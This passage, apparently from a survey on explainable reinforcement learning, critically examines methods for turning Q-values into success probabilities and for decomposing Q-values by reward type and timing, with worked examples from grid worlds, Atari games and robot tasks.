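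The policy's action probabilities cannot replace a learned probability of success. A robot moving with an empty gripper may be as likely to open it as to close it, and the task will succeed either way. The raw action probabilities mostly scored worse than 0.25 when used as estimates of success.

A good Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and an explanation needs both. Calibration means that when the agent predicts a 70% chance of success, it succeeds about 70% of the time. Discrimination means that its predictions differ between attempts that succeed and attempts that fail. An agent that always predicts its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but it can't explain why it chose one action over another. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training a language-model agent to predict its failures lowered its mean confidence from 0.475 to between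 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the training variant, while the real success rate per step was 0.057. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success is rare, and the trained agent still overstated its chances by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues have some evidence that their predictor can also distinguish between actions. On three unseen LIBERO tasks, they sampled ten candidate actions from OpenVLA, simulated each one a step ahead, and executed the one with the highest predicted success. The success rate reached 55%, an improvement of 13% over the unaided policy. A predictor that estimated only the average over actions would not have helped. The method requires a simulator while the robot acts.

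All of these predictors describe a fixed policy. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) periodically retrain theirs on new attempts as the policy improves. It is a vision-language model that reads the task description and the latest camera images. It is trained to predict the outcome at the last step and, at every earlier step, to match its own prediction for the next step. In one failed attempt to put a bowl on a plate, the predicted chance of success rises as the robot lifts the bowl, then drops when the placement becomes unstable. The mean squared error against outcomes was 0.06 on LIBERO and 0.04 on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks. These errors are low, but they don't establish that attempts given a 70% chance halfway through succeed 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues also give some failed attempts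 a "soft" target instead of 0, which helps training but would push the output above the true chance of success.

One method uses the prediction as a reward, with a penalty at each step equal to the predicted chance of failure. Unlike the P-table, this predictor therefore influences the policy it describes. On real robots, policies trained with the updated predictor did 8% to 12% better than policies trained with a fixed one on the same amount of data, which suggests that a fixed predictor becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

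## Converting a Q-value directly into a probability

A P-table or a second network has to learn its estimates from scratch, and until it has, the robot can't say much about its chances of success. Cruz and colleagues' third method avoids this by using a logarithmic formula to turn a Q-value into a number between 0 and 1, the converted success score, which the robot presents as its probability of success. They call the method introspection-based because the robot looks only at its own Q-values. The method needs no extra memory and uses the same values that drive the choice of action. Its weakness is that the score mostly measures how soon a reward will come.

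### From a value to a distance to a percentage

Cruz and colleagues start from a simplified picture in which the only reward, R, comes at the end of the task and the agent is sure to get it. The Q-value is then R with n discounts applied:

Q(s, a) ≈ R · γⁿ

Solving for n gives the agent's distance from the reward:

n ≈ log_γ (Q / R)

In room 0, a perfect robot's best Q-value is 0.81, so n is 2. Cruz and colleagues describe n as the number of actions to the reward. Strictly it is one less, because discounting doesn't touch the reward of the last move. They then turn the distance into a score:

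score = (1 − σ) · [ n / (2 log_γ 10) + 1 ] = (1 − σ) · [ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1 ]

The two forms are equal because dividing by log_γ 10 only changes the base of the logarithm. When γ is 0.9, log_γ 10 is about −21.9, so the score falls as the distance grows. Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1.

The steps up to the distance follow from the assumptions, but probability theory doesn't justify the conversion from distance to score. Cruz and colleagues chose the base of 10, the factor of ½ and the added 1 so that the curve would resemble those of the other two methods and lie in a plausible range. With σ at 0, a Q-value of R therefore scores 100%, a Q-value of R/10 scores 50%, and a Q-value of R/100 scores 0%.

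In the 2022 user study by Cruz and colleagues, a robot in room 0 explains that it moved right either because this has a Q-value of 0.621 or because it has an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. With R = 1 and σ = 0, the formula converts the first figure into the second: the logarithm of 0.621 is −0.207, half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897.

The factor 1 − σ corrects for moves that go wrong, where σ is the probability that a move doesn't lead where the agent intended. σ is 0 in the six rooms with reliable moves and 0.1 in the version with unreliable ones. The correction is crude. It is applied only once, whether the goal is one move away or ten. The agent also learned its Q-values from moves that sometimes went wrong, so the values already include that risk, and multiplying by the factor counts it twice. The correction also requires knowing σ, which would probably differ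 from room to room in a real building.

### What the score measures

When σ is 0 and γ is 0.9, the score is simply

1 − 0.0229 n

The score reaches zero at about 44 discounts. With γ at 0.99, the same formula becomes 1 − 0.00218 n and reaches zero at about 458 discounts. The table gives the scores of an agent that is certain to succeed.

| Discounts to the reward | Score at γ = 0.9 | Score at γ = 0.99 |
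|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 98% |
| 44 | 0% | 90% |
| 100 | 0% | 78% |
| 458 | 0% | 0% |

Every entry should be 100%. The designer picks the discount factor to make learning work well, and changing it from 0.9 to 0.99 can raise the score from 0% to 90% without changing any of the agent's moves.

The score errs in the other direction when the reward is close but uncertain. Suppose the agent is one move from the end, so there are no later moves to discount. If failure gives a reward of 0, the Q-value is already the probability of success, and the formula distorts it. If failure gives a reward of -1, as an exit from the six rooms is supposed to, both the Q-value and the score are lower.

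| True chance of success | Score, failure costs nothing | Score, failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 75% | 94% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | none (Q = 0) |
| 25% | 70% | none (Q = −0.5) |
| 10% | 50% | none (Q = −0.8) |

With γ at 0.9, the conversion gives 85% for a 50% chance of winning on the next move, but 0% for a certain win 45 moves away. Someone choosing between two robots by these percentages would pick the one less likely to win.

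The conversion fixes one fault of the raw Q-value, because multiplying every reward by ten scales Q and R equally and leaves the score unchanged. It also keeps the actions in order as long as the Q-values are positive and clipping creates no ties, so a greedy agent always takes the action with the highest score. A counted or learned probability can't guarantee this, because the agent doesn't use it to choose.

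The gaps between the scores are less reliable than their order. Q-values of 0.9 and 0.8 give scores of 98% and 95%, while 0.15 and 0.05 give 59% and 35%. Both pairs of Q-values differ by 0.1, and the softmax rule treats them identically, but the scores a listener hears differ by 3 percentage points for the first pair and 24 for the second.

The same stretching of small values makes the score rise quickly early in training. After three successes in a row by the same route, the P-table gives the three doors, from first to last, 3%, 22% and 66%. The Q-values are about 0.02, 0.19 and 0.66, which convert to scores of 17%, 64% and 91%. Both methods use the same three runs, so the higher scores come entirely from the logarithm.

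This method would be less misleading if it reported n instead of converting it into a probability. For the robot with a Q-value of 0.621, n is 4.5, so the robot could answer that it expects to reach the table in five or six moves. This answer makes sense when success is nearly certain.

### Changing the score without changing the behavior

The safest way to give an agent extra rewards for progress is potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for more promising states. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

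γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that this extra reward preserves the optimal policy. It also showed that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the task.

The extra rewards nearly all cancel, because each move adds the discounted potential of the next state and the following move subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s) remains if the potential is zero in the states where an episode ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for any fixed policy, shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s). A greedy agent therefore still chooses the same action. Softmax probabilities don't change either, because every exponential is multiplied by the same factor.

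The converted score does change, because it depends on the level of a Q-value and not only on its difference from the others. As an example, we can use the earlier illustrative values for room 0, keeping R at 1.

| Potential of room 0 | Q for left and right | Score | Q for staying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.04 | 100% | 0.96 | 99% |
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.74 | 93% | 0.66 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 69% | 0.16 | 60% |
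| 0.7 | 0.04 | 30% | −0.04 | none |

In every row the robot chooses among the three actions with the same probabilities and reaches the table equally often. The worst case is an ideal potential, where Φ(s) equals the value of the best action in each state. The agent then learns very easily, but the best action ends up with a Q-value of exactly 0 and every worse action with a negative one, so none of them has a usable score.

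The problem also arises while agents are still learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose Q-values start out higher by the shaping potential, Φ(s). Under a broad class of choice rules, two such robots given the same random draws would go through the same doors in every episode. Their recorded success rates and P-tables would be identical, yet converting their Q-values directly into probabilities could give one a 93% chance of success and the other 30%.

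If the designer knows the potential, the program can add Φ(s) back to the Q-value before converting it, which is simple when the potential is fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that give the learner extra guidance, many of which adapt that guidance during training. With those adaptive methods, the program would have to work out how much of each Q-value came from guidance that has since changed. If the guidance doesn't take the form of a potential, there may be no simple term to add back.

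### Negative Q-values

A negative number has no logarithm, so the formula is undefined for a negative Q-value. The printed algorithm clips low results to 0 but doesn't cover this case. Cruz and colleagues evidently set the probability to 0 here too, because in the user study a move with a Q-value of −1 has a 0% probability of reaching the table.

A score of 0% is reasonable for a door that leads straight out of the level, but an action with a negative Q-value can still succeed. Cruz and colleagues introduce success probabilities with the starting square of the 3-by-4 grid world, where all four Q-values are negative, yet going down and going right usually led to the goal. The formula would give all four moves 0%, which is badly wrong for those two and leaves the robot unable to answer "why down rather than right?"

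### How closely the three methods agree

Cruz and colleagues tested the three methods on the move out of room 0, averaging over their 20 agents. They used the recorded success rate as the baseline and calculated the mean squared error of the other two methods against it. As a control, they made a fourth series by adding 20% random noise to the baseline.

| Error against the recorded rate | Left | Right | Stay |
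|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable moves: learned probability | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
| Reliable moves: converted score | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
| Reliable moves: noisy control | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| Unreliable moves: learned probability | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| Unreliable moves: converted score | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| Unreliable moves: noisy control | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

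Taking the square roots of these errors expresses them in percentage points. The converted score typically differs from the recorded rate by 7 to 10 points, the learned probability by 10 to 13, and the control by 13 to 16. In one case, where the agent goes right and its moves are unreliable, the learned probability does slightly worse than the noise control. Cruz and colleagues also found high correlations among the three methods and lower ones for the control. They conclude that either of the two methods that use fewer resources can replace counting.

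The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. All three series start low and rise as the robot learns, and any two steadily rising curves correlate well, whatever they measure. The designers also shaped the formula to resemble the other two methods, which partly explains the good match on this task. With three-move routes and γ at 0.9, the formula gives a perfect robot 95% in room 0. Lowering γ to 0.5 would reduce that to 70%, although the robot would still always reach the table.

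More importantly, the baseline is the counted success rate, which lags behind the policy's true rate as the robot improves. Suppose the robot's true chance of success is now 90% but its recorded rate is 80%. A method that reports 82% would score better than one that correctly reports 90%. Part of the learned probability's larger error may therefore reflect greater accuracy, but only test runs with each policy frozen could show whether it does.

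Room 0 is also an undemanding place to test an explanation, because its three actions end up with nearly the same chance of success. Room 1 is more informative. There the right door leads toward the table and the left one leads out of the level. Cruz and colleagues give the figures after 300 episodes with unreliable moves:

| From room 1 | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 86.91% | 4.76% |
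| Learned probability | 93.75% | 14.60% |
| Converted score | 85.93% | 22.67% |
| Q-value | 0.8166 | 0.1202 |

The converted score is within a point of the recorded rate for going right, but nearly five times the recorded rate for going left. Raw Q-values read as percentages would be 82% and 12%, which are closer to the record than the learned probability for both doors, and closer than the converted score for the left one. Any of these figures would support the right answer to "why not left?" because the difference between the doors is so large, but a 23% chance of success makes the left door sound risky, while 5% makes it sound nearly hopeless.

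This task is small enough to estimate the true chances of success by hand. A move works with probability 0.9. Assume that the other 0.1 is split evenly between the two remaining outcomes, and that the robot always heads for the table after its first move. In the room next to the goal, its chance of success, x, satisfies x = 0.9 + 0.05x, which gives 94.7%. The chance of success after choosing to go right from room 1, y, satisfies y = 0.9x + 0.05y, which gives 89.8%. Going left succeeds only if the move goes wrong, so its chance is 0.05x + 0.05y, or 9.2%. A softmax robot would do slightly worse because it sometimes chooses a less direct move. On these assumptions, the recorded rate for going left is only about half the true chance, and the converted score is more than twice the true chance.

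### Printed scores that don't fit the formula

With σ at 0.1, a Q-value of 0.8166 converts to 86.0%, close to the printed 85.93%. A Q-value of 0.1202 converts to 48.6%, more than double the printed 22.67%.

Averaging over agents could explain this. The printed Q-value is presumably the mean over the 20 agents, and the printed score is presumably the mean of their individual scores. The logarithm is steeper for small values, so the average of several scores is lower than the score of the average Q-value. Suppose six agents had a Q-value of 0.40 for the left door and the other fourteen had 0. The six would each score 72% and the rest 0%, so the mean Q-value would be 0.12 and the mean score 22%. Such a spread is plausible for a door the agents rarely use, because one slip into a good room raises an agent's estimate from 0 to more than 0.2. The agents probably differ much less for the right door,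 so the order of averaging and converting hardly matters there.

It is odd that the mean Q-value for the left door is positive. If leaving the level carries a penalty of 1, an agent that otherwise makes no mistakes should have Q-values of about −0.83 for the left door and 0.70 for the right. Without the penalty, the values should be about 0.08 and 0.80, which are much closer to the reported 0.12 and 0.82. The agents in this experiment may therefore have received no penalty for leaving. With the penalty, most agents would have had a negative Q-value for going left, which the formula could not have converted into a probability.

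Averaging can't explain the mismatch in another published pair. In the real-world trial, the alternative to the Q-value of 0.744 was a 95.8% probability of reaching the table. The formula converts 0.744 to 93.6%, and averaging would make the published probability lower than that. A probability of 95.8% needs a Q-value of about 0.82, so the two numbers probably come from different agents or different points in training, or one is a misprint. The two-point gap wouldn't matter to someone hearing the explanation, but this pair doesn't confirm the formula.

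### Sorting objects from camera images

The conversion should be most useful in the object-sorting task, because counting fails on camera images and a learned probability would need a second network. The robot arm can grab, drop, move left or move right, and it has to move six objects from a central table to two side tables according to their class. Sorting an object wrongly brings a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, and each step beyond the minimum of 18 brings a penalty of 0.01.

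Cruz and colleagues trained 10 agents for 300 episodes. In the starting position, the Q-value for grabbing an object rose from about 0.25 to 0.45, and its converted score rose from about 50% to 60%. They suggest that the robot could explain that grabbing has a 59% chance of sorting all the objects, compared with 38% for moving left. They don't compare these figures with how often the robot sorted all the objects.

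The derivation doesn't fit this task, because the robot earns rewards throughout the episode, not only at the end. A perfect run earns 3 points in total. If the arm sorts one object every three moves, the discounted return from the start is 1.12, and with R = 3 the formula gives a faultless robot only a 79% probability of success. The value of R is also uncertain. *Explainable robotic systems* defines it as the reward for completing the task, which could mean the final 1 point, while the user study defines it as the total reward. The published scores are consistent with R = 3. Using R = 1 would add 24 percentage points to every score.

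A more serious problem is that the network's last layer is a softmax function, so its four outputs are always positive and add up to 1. They therefore can't be estimates of the return, which here can exceed 1 or be negative. An untrained network with four equal outputs gives each action 0.25, which the formula turns into 46%. The published curve starts close to this value, so the formula apparently gives the arm nearly even odds of sorting six objects before it has learned anything. The formula also can't give any action a probability above 76%, because no output can exceed 1.

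The user study quotes three of these pairs.

| Action | Q-value | Printed score | Formula, with R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab an object | 0.465 | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Move right | 0.237 | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Move left | 0.161 | 38.4% | 36.5% |

Cruz and colleagues smoothed their curves, which may account for the small discrepancies. The ten-point discrepancy for moving right is harder to explain, and it matters for a contrastive question. Grabbing scores 15 points higher than moving right under the formula, but only 6 points higher in the printed scores.

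### Tasks without a final reward

Many tasks have no final reward to serve as R. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used the largest reward obtainable in a single step instead. They trained nine agents to play the arcade game Space Invaders for 50 million steps with Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. After training, all nine could destroy the swarm of alien ships. In the opening position, the average Q-values of the six actions were between 6.85 and 7.15, and the converted scores were between 67.8% and 68.8%.

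Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that scores so close together are a poor basis for contrastive answers. They suspect the agent can complete the task whichever action it starts with. They are probably right, and the problem lies more in the situation than in the formula, because there may be no good reason to prefer one action to another in the first frame of a long game.

The absolute size of the scores is harder to defend. They are consistent with a maximum reward of 30 points, the value of a ship in the top row. But an extra ship that sometimes crosses the screen is worth 200 points, and with 200 as the maximum, the same Q-values convert to about 27%. Neither conversion measures the chance of destroying the swarm. When R is the largest single reward, Q/R is not a power of γ, so the argument from distance fails. A Q-value can also exceed R. If an agent earns 1 point on every step forever,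 R is 1, but the Q-value is 100 when γ is 0.99.

Shaping causes trouble here in a very simple form. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. In a game that never ended, an extra point per step would therefore leave the best policy alone. With γ at 0.99, it would also raise every Q-value by 100. Values near 7 would become values near 107, far above the new maximum reward of 31, and every action would score 100%. (When episodes end, the equivalence breaks down, because final states need a potential of zero and a bonus per step rewards the agent for stalling.)

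For the racing car in the previous section, clipping at 100% cut off part of the results. *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* therefore rescales the scores so that the lowest in a set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes the effect of R, σ and the constants in the formula, since they shift or stretch all the scores alike. Each rescaled score gives the position of log Q between the smallest and largest values in the set. The average of 0.62 describes that position and would match the share of laps the car finished only by coincidence.

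In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) rescale the Q-values before taking the logarithm so that they can use negative ones. In their simulation, a drone searches for a mailbox on a square 40 meters wide, moving one meter at a time in one of four directions. The drone gains 100 points for finding the mailbox and 1 for getting closer, and loses 100 for trying to leave the square. In the episodic version, each search ends when the drone finds the mailbox or after 150 steps. In the non-episodic version, a new mailbox appears as soon as the drone finds the old one.

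For each state, Schroeter and colleagues take the lowest and highest Q-values observed for any action and map that range onto the range from just above 0 to R. They trained five agents on each version for 35,000 steps. Near the bottom right corner, where the mailbox is usually to the left or ahead, the drone's sample answer in the version with episodes gives a 97% chance of success for moving left and 88% for moving right. Near the top left corner in the endless version, the chances are 95% for moving right and 86% for moving forward. In both corners, moving toward the middle of the square has the higher chance of success, as Schroeter and colleagues expected.

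The rescaling is enough to produce the high figures, which Schroeter and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the task. The highest Q-value ever observed in a state scores about 100% by construction, and the logarithm raises the others. A value halfway up the range scores 85%, and one a tenth of the way up scores 50%. The 88% for moving right corresponds to a value about 57% of the way up. If a drone never found a mailbox and all its Q-values in some state lay between −100 and −90, the probability given for its best action would still be close to 100%. Schroeter and colleagues admit this flaw and leave it for future work.

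Their rescaling solves the shaping problem, since subtracting the same potential from every Q-value in a state shifts the whole range and leaves each value's position within it unchanged. It does this by discarding the level of the Q-values and keeping only how the actions compare. This can explain why the drone went left and not right, but it contains no information about whether the drone will find the mailbox.

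In the endless version, it is unclear what a 95% chance of success refers to. No episode ends, so nothing counts as a failure, and a drone moving at random inside the square would almost certainly find the mailbox eventually. A probability of success needs a definite event and a deadline, such as finding the next mailbox within 50 moves. A learned prediction can be defined to include both, but a Q-value adds up rewards from this mailbox and all later ones, and no formula can recover the separate rewards from that sum.

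## Splitting a Q-value by type and time of reward

An agent can keep its rewards separate while it learns, although no formula can split a finished Q-value into them afterwards. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) separate rewards by type in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. When a car in a racing game swerves, for instance, separate values for progress and for crashes can show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

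### One value for each kind of reward

The designer writes the reward as a sum of types, and the Q-value splits the same way:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), with both sums over the reward types c

Q_c is the expected return from rewards of type c alone. The agent still picks its actions by the total.

The six-room task has two natural types, the +1 for the table and the −1 for an exit. For room 1 with unreliable moves, the assumptions behind the earlier hand calculation give these parts:

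| From room 1 | Table | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Left | 0.08 | −0.91 | −0.83 |

If someone asks why the robot didn't go left, it can answer that the right door makes reaching the table more likely and leaving the level less likely. This method works even though the total for left is negative, which the logarithmic formula couldn't convert.

### Every part must follow the same policy

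The parts add up to the true Q-value only if they all describe the same future behavior. After each move, the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state and uses it to update every part:

a⁺ = the action b that maximizes Σ Q_c(s′, b)

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

An older method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), updates each part of the Q-value using the action that is best for that part. Suppose an agent stands between gold worth 10 and treasure worth 15. Taking either one ends the episode, and γ is 0.99.

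| Action | Gold part | Treasure part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the gold | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take the treasure | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait, with one shared policy | 0 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
| Wait, with a separate policy for each part | 9.9 | 14.85 | 24.75 |

If each part has its own policy, waiting has the highest total, because one part is calculated as if the agent takes the gold next and the other as if it takes the treasure. The same is true after every wait, so the agent never takes either.

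Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. In the square below the best treasure, the HRA agent kept trying to move right, into a wall, until the episode ended. Its values for every move except taking the treasure included reward from gold that it never went to get. The agents with a shared policy learned the best route, and the parts of their Q-values were very close to the exact values.

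Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, for agents that store their values in a table, the parts converge to the correct values under the usual conditions for Q-learning. When actions tie, though, the split can depend on how the tie is broken. If the gold and the treasure were both worth 10, waiting would be worth 9.9 in total, but an arbitrary choice between them would decide which part gets the 9.9.

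A SARSA version also keeps the parts consistent. However, Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that SARSA values include the effects of exploration, which can make explanations of the finished, greedy agent counterintuitive. This was hardly noticeable in their grid world because the SARSA parts were also very close to the exact values.

### Comparing two actions part by part

A reward difference explanation subtracts the parts of one action from those of another:

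Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Positive differences are advantages of a₁ and negative ones are disadvantages. The differences add up to the gap between the two Q-values. For right over left in room 1, the differences are +0.72 for the table and +0.81 for the exit.

Such a list gets long when there are many types. OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2, for example, used more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, which gives the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, and then the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. The program finds it in four steps:

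1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages. Call the result d.
2. Take the advantages in order of size, largest first, until their sum exceeds d.
3. Drop the smallest of these advantages and add up the rest. Call the result v.
4. Take the disadvantages in order of size, largest first, until their sum exceeds v.

Suppose a delivery robot takes the road and not the path through the park, with these differences:

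| Part | Road minus park |
|---|---|
| Fewer collisions | +6 |
| Smoother ride for the parcel | +4 |
| Later delivery | −7 |
| More battery use | −1 |

The disadvantages add up to d = 8. The advantage of 6 for collisions is too small to outweigh them, but adding the 4 for gentler treatment of the parcel gives 10, so the explanation needs both advantages. Without the smaller advantage, v = 6. The disadvantage of 7 for later delivery is enough to exceed v, so the explanation can leave out battery use. The robot can answer that the road is safer and gentler on the parcel, although the parcel arrives later.

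The explanation depends on how the designer divides the reward. If the designer had counted collisions with people and collisions with vehicles separately, at +3 each, the three advantages would be 4, 3 and 3, and all three would be needed to exceed 8. Dropping a 3 would leave v = 7. The 7 for later delivery doesn't exceed that, so battery use would have to be included again. The explanation would grow from three parts to five, even though the robot's behavior and total values would be the same.

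When an action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty to show that it is better in every respect. Naming the largest advantage would probably help a listener more.

### Moving left in Gopher

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots from a gopher. The agent gets a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one situation it moves left, and the foil (the alternative action used for comparison) is to move left and strike at the same time.

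| Action | Gopher part | Ground part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left-fire | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The agent moves left because that is better for hitting the gopher, and this advantage outweighs a slight disadvantage in filling holes. The agent expects to fill holes after either action, so the ground part differs little between them, even though it supplies 44% of the value of moving left. A listener who saw only the parts for moving left might therefore think that filling holes was a major reason for the choice.

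The comparison also shows how strong the preference is. *Strategy Masking* (2025) gives each part a weight that users can change during or after training to alter the agent's behavior. In the Gopher case, left-fire would have the higher total only if the weight of the gopher part fell below 0.047 / 0.396, or about 12% of its present level. This calculation applies to only one move, because the learned parts are estimates based on the agent following its old policy afterward.

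### Finding faults in a lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues expected their method to help experts first, and they illustrate how with their second test, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. The reward has separate terms for crashing, landing safely and using fuel, along with shaping rewards for properties such as low speed and closeness to the pad.

Juozapaitis and colleagues expected avoiding a crash to matter most near the pad, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the explanation. They found the same at other decision points and concluded that the real reward had hardly any influence on the agent's decisions. This conclusion may be too strong, because a pilot can usually correct one badly timed burst on the next move. A single action therefore changes the chance of a crash very little, even if the crash penalty strongly influenced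 the policy the agent learned.

Strictly potential-based shaping changes every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so the shaping parts of the Q-values should cancel when we compare two actions in that state. If they don't, either the shaping isn't strictly potential-based or the learned values are wrong.

Splitting the Q-value by reward type also exposed a bug in training. Some types contain only penalties, so their values can't be positive, but the HRA agent gave some of them huge positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, which produced small positive errors early on that later updates amplified. A total that mixes rewards and penalties can have either sign, so it would have hidden the error.

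The method also works for some agents that don't choose actions directly by Q-value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic algorithms, in which one network picks the actions and another estimates their value. The paper uses the parts of the value estimate to diagnose design problems.

### When the reward comes

In the Gopher case, Lu and colleagues think the agent moves left first so that it can hit the gopher and fill the hole together a moment later. The difference of +0.396 can't confirm this, because it has no information about timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by time instead of type.

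Their introductory example is a drone that can go down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. With γ at 0.95, these are the discounted rewards:

| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down only because the coins come sooner, which the two Q-values alone don't reveal.

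For each action, the network has one output for the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one more for all later reward. It learns the first output from the reward received, and each later one from the next state's prediction for one step sooner, multiplied by γ. The next action is again the one with the highest total, so all the outputs describe one policy. Many reward sequences have the same total, and training only the total didn't produce the right sequence.

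Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to make these predictions. Training ran about 10% slower. In a test with N = 25, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games (e.g. 399 against 387 in Breakout). Because retraining produces a new agent, the predictions explain that agent's choices and not necessarily those of the original.

In Space Invaders, the program counts every reward as 1, so the expected reward at a step, before discounting, is a real probability, unlike a converted success score. It is the chance of getting a reward at that step. Towers and colleagues compared the agents' scores and total Q-values with those of the originals, but neither comparison tests whether rewards arrive when the network predicts them.

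Their contrastive example comes from Seaquest, where the agent controls a submarine, and compares firing with doing nothing for one step. (A caption calls the actions left and right, but the text describes firing and waiting.) If the agent fires, it expects a reward soon, and if it waits, it expects one a little later. After that, the two predictions converge. Towers and colleagues infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire on the next step or soon after.

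Two such actions have nearly equal Q-values. If firing brought a reward of 1 in five steps and waiting brought the same reward in eight, their Q-values would be 0.951 and 0.923 with γ = 0.99. "Firing gets the same reward three steps sooner" explains the gap of 0.028 far better than the two numbers do.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits the Q-value by both the time and type of reward. The method trains separate predictors for an already trained policy, so the agent needs no retraining, but it doesn't use their predictions to choose actions. The predictors can be applied to both the chosen action and the foil, and can also estimate the probability of particular events.

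The predictions stop after H steps. With rewards between −1 and 1, the part of the Q-value they leave out is at most

γᴴ / (1 − γ)

If each reward is at most 1, rewards beyond a 40-step forecast can add at most about 0.15 to a Q-value when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, they can add up to about 67, and the largest possible Q-value is 100. A short forecast can therefore leave out most of the reward the agent expects. Towers and colleagues avoid this by including all later rewards in their last output, but that output doesn't show when those rewards arrive.

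### Who chooses the types

Milani and colleagues note that the designer of the explanation splits the reward before the agent starts learning. Splitting an existing reward doesn't change which policy is best. But many tasks reward only final success, so they have no reward types to separate. Saulières counts ten works that explain choices through expected rewards and sixteen that use expected states. The need for a divisible reward may be one reason for the difference.

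An earlier paper by the Gopher group, *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), notes that most robot tasks have an undivided reward like this and creates reward types from the properties of objects. A robot arm has to pick up colored cubes and leave the bowls. It earns 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, plus up to 1 depending on where the object's color comes in the rainbow. With these rewards kept separate, the arm chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 88% for an agent trained on their sum. Its explanations refer to shape and color because those are the properties the designers rewarded. Adding such a reward to a task only to make it explainable may change how the robot behaves.

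Two errors in the same paper show why it is worth checking that the parts add up. In a sample scene, the chosen blue cube has values of 0.557 for color and 0.516 for shape, and a second blue cube has 0.577 and 0.426. The paper prints the differences as −0.02 and −0.09, which would make the chosen cube worse on both color and shape, but the shape difference should be +0.09. In the comparison with a red cube, the printed shape difference is −0.279 and should be −0.229. Lu and colleagues gave these numbers to ChatGPT to turn into answers. A program could have caught both errors by comparing the sum of the differences with the difference between the totals.

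A language model can also propose the types. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite the code of a reward function so that it returns a separate amount for each named part. The program then simulates the most likely future after an action and adds up the rewards by part and by time step. The agent, which controls the water levels in four connected tanks, needs no retraining. However, the method needs the reward code and a simulator, and simulating only the most likely future leaves out other possible outcomes. The system matches users' questions to the right explanation tool with 96.7% accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure whether it splits rewards correctly.

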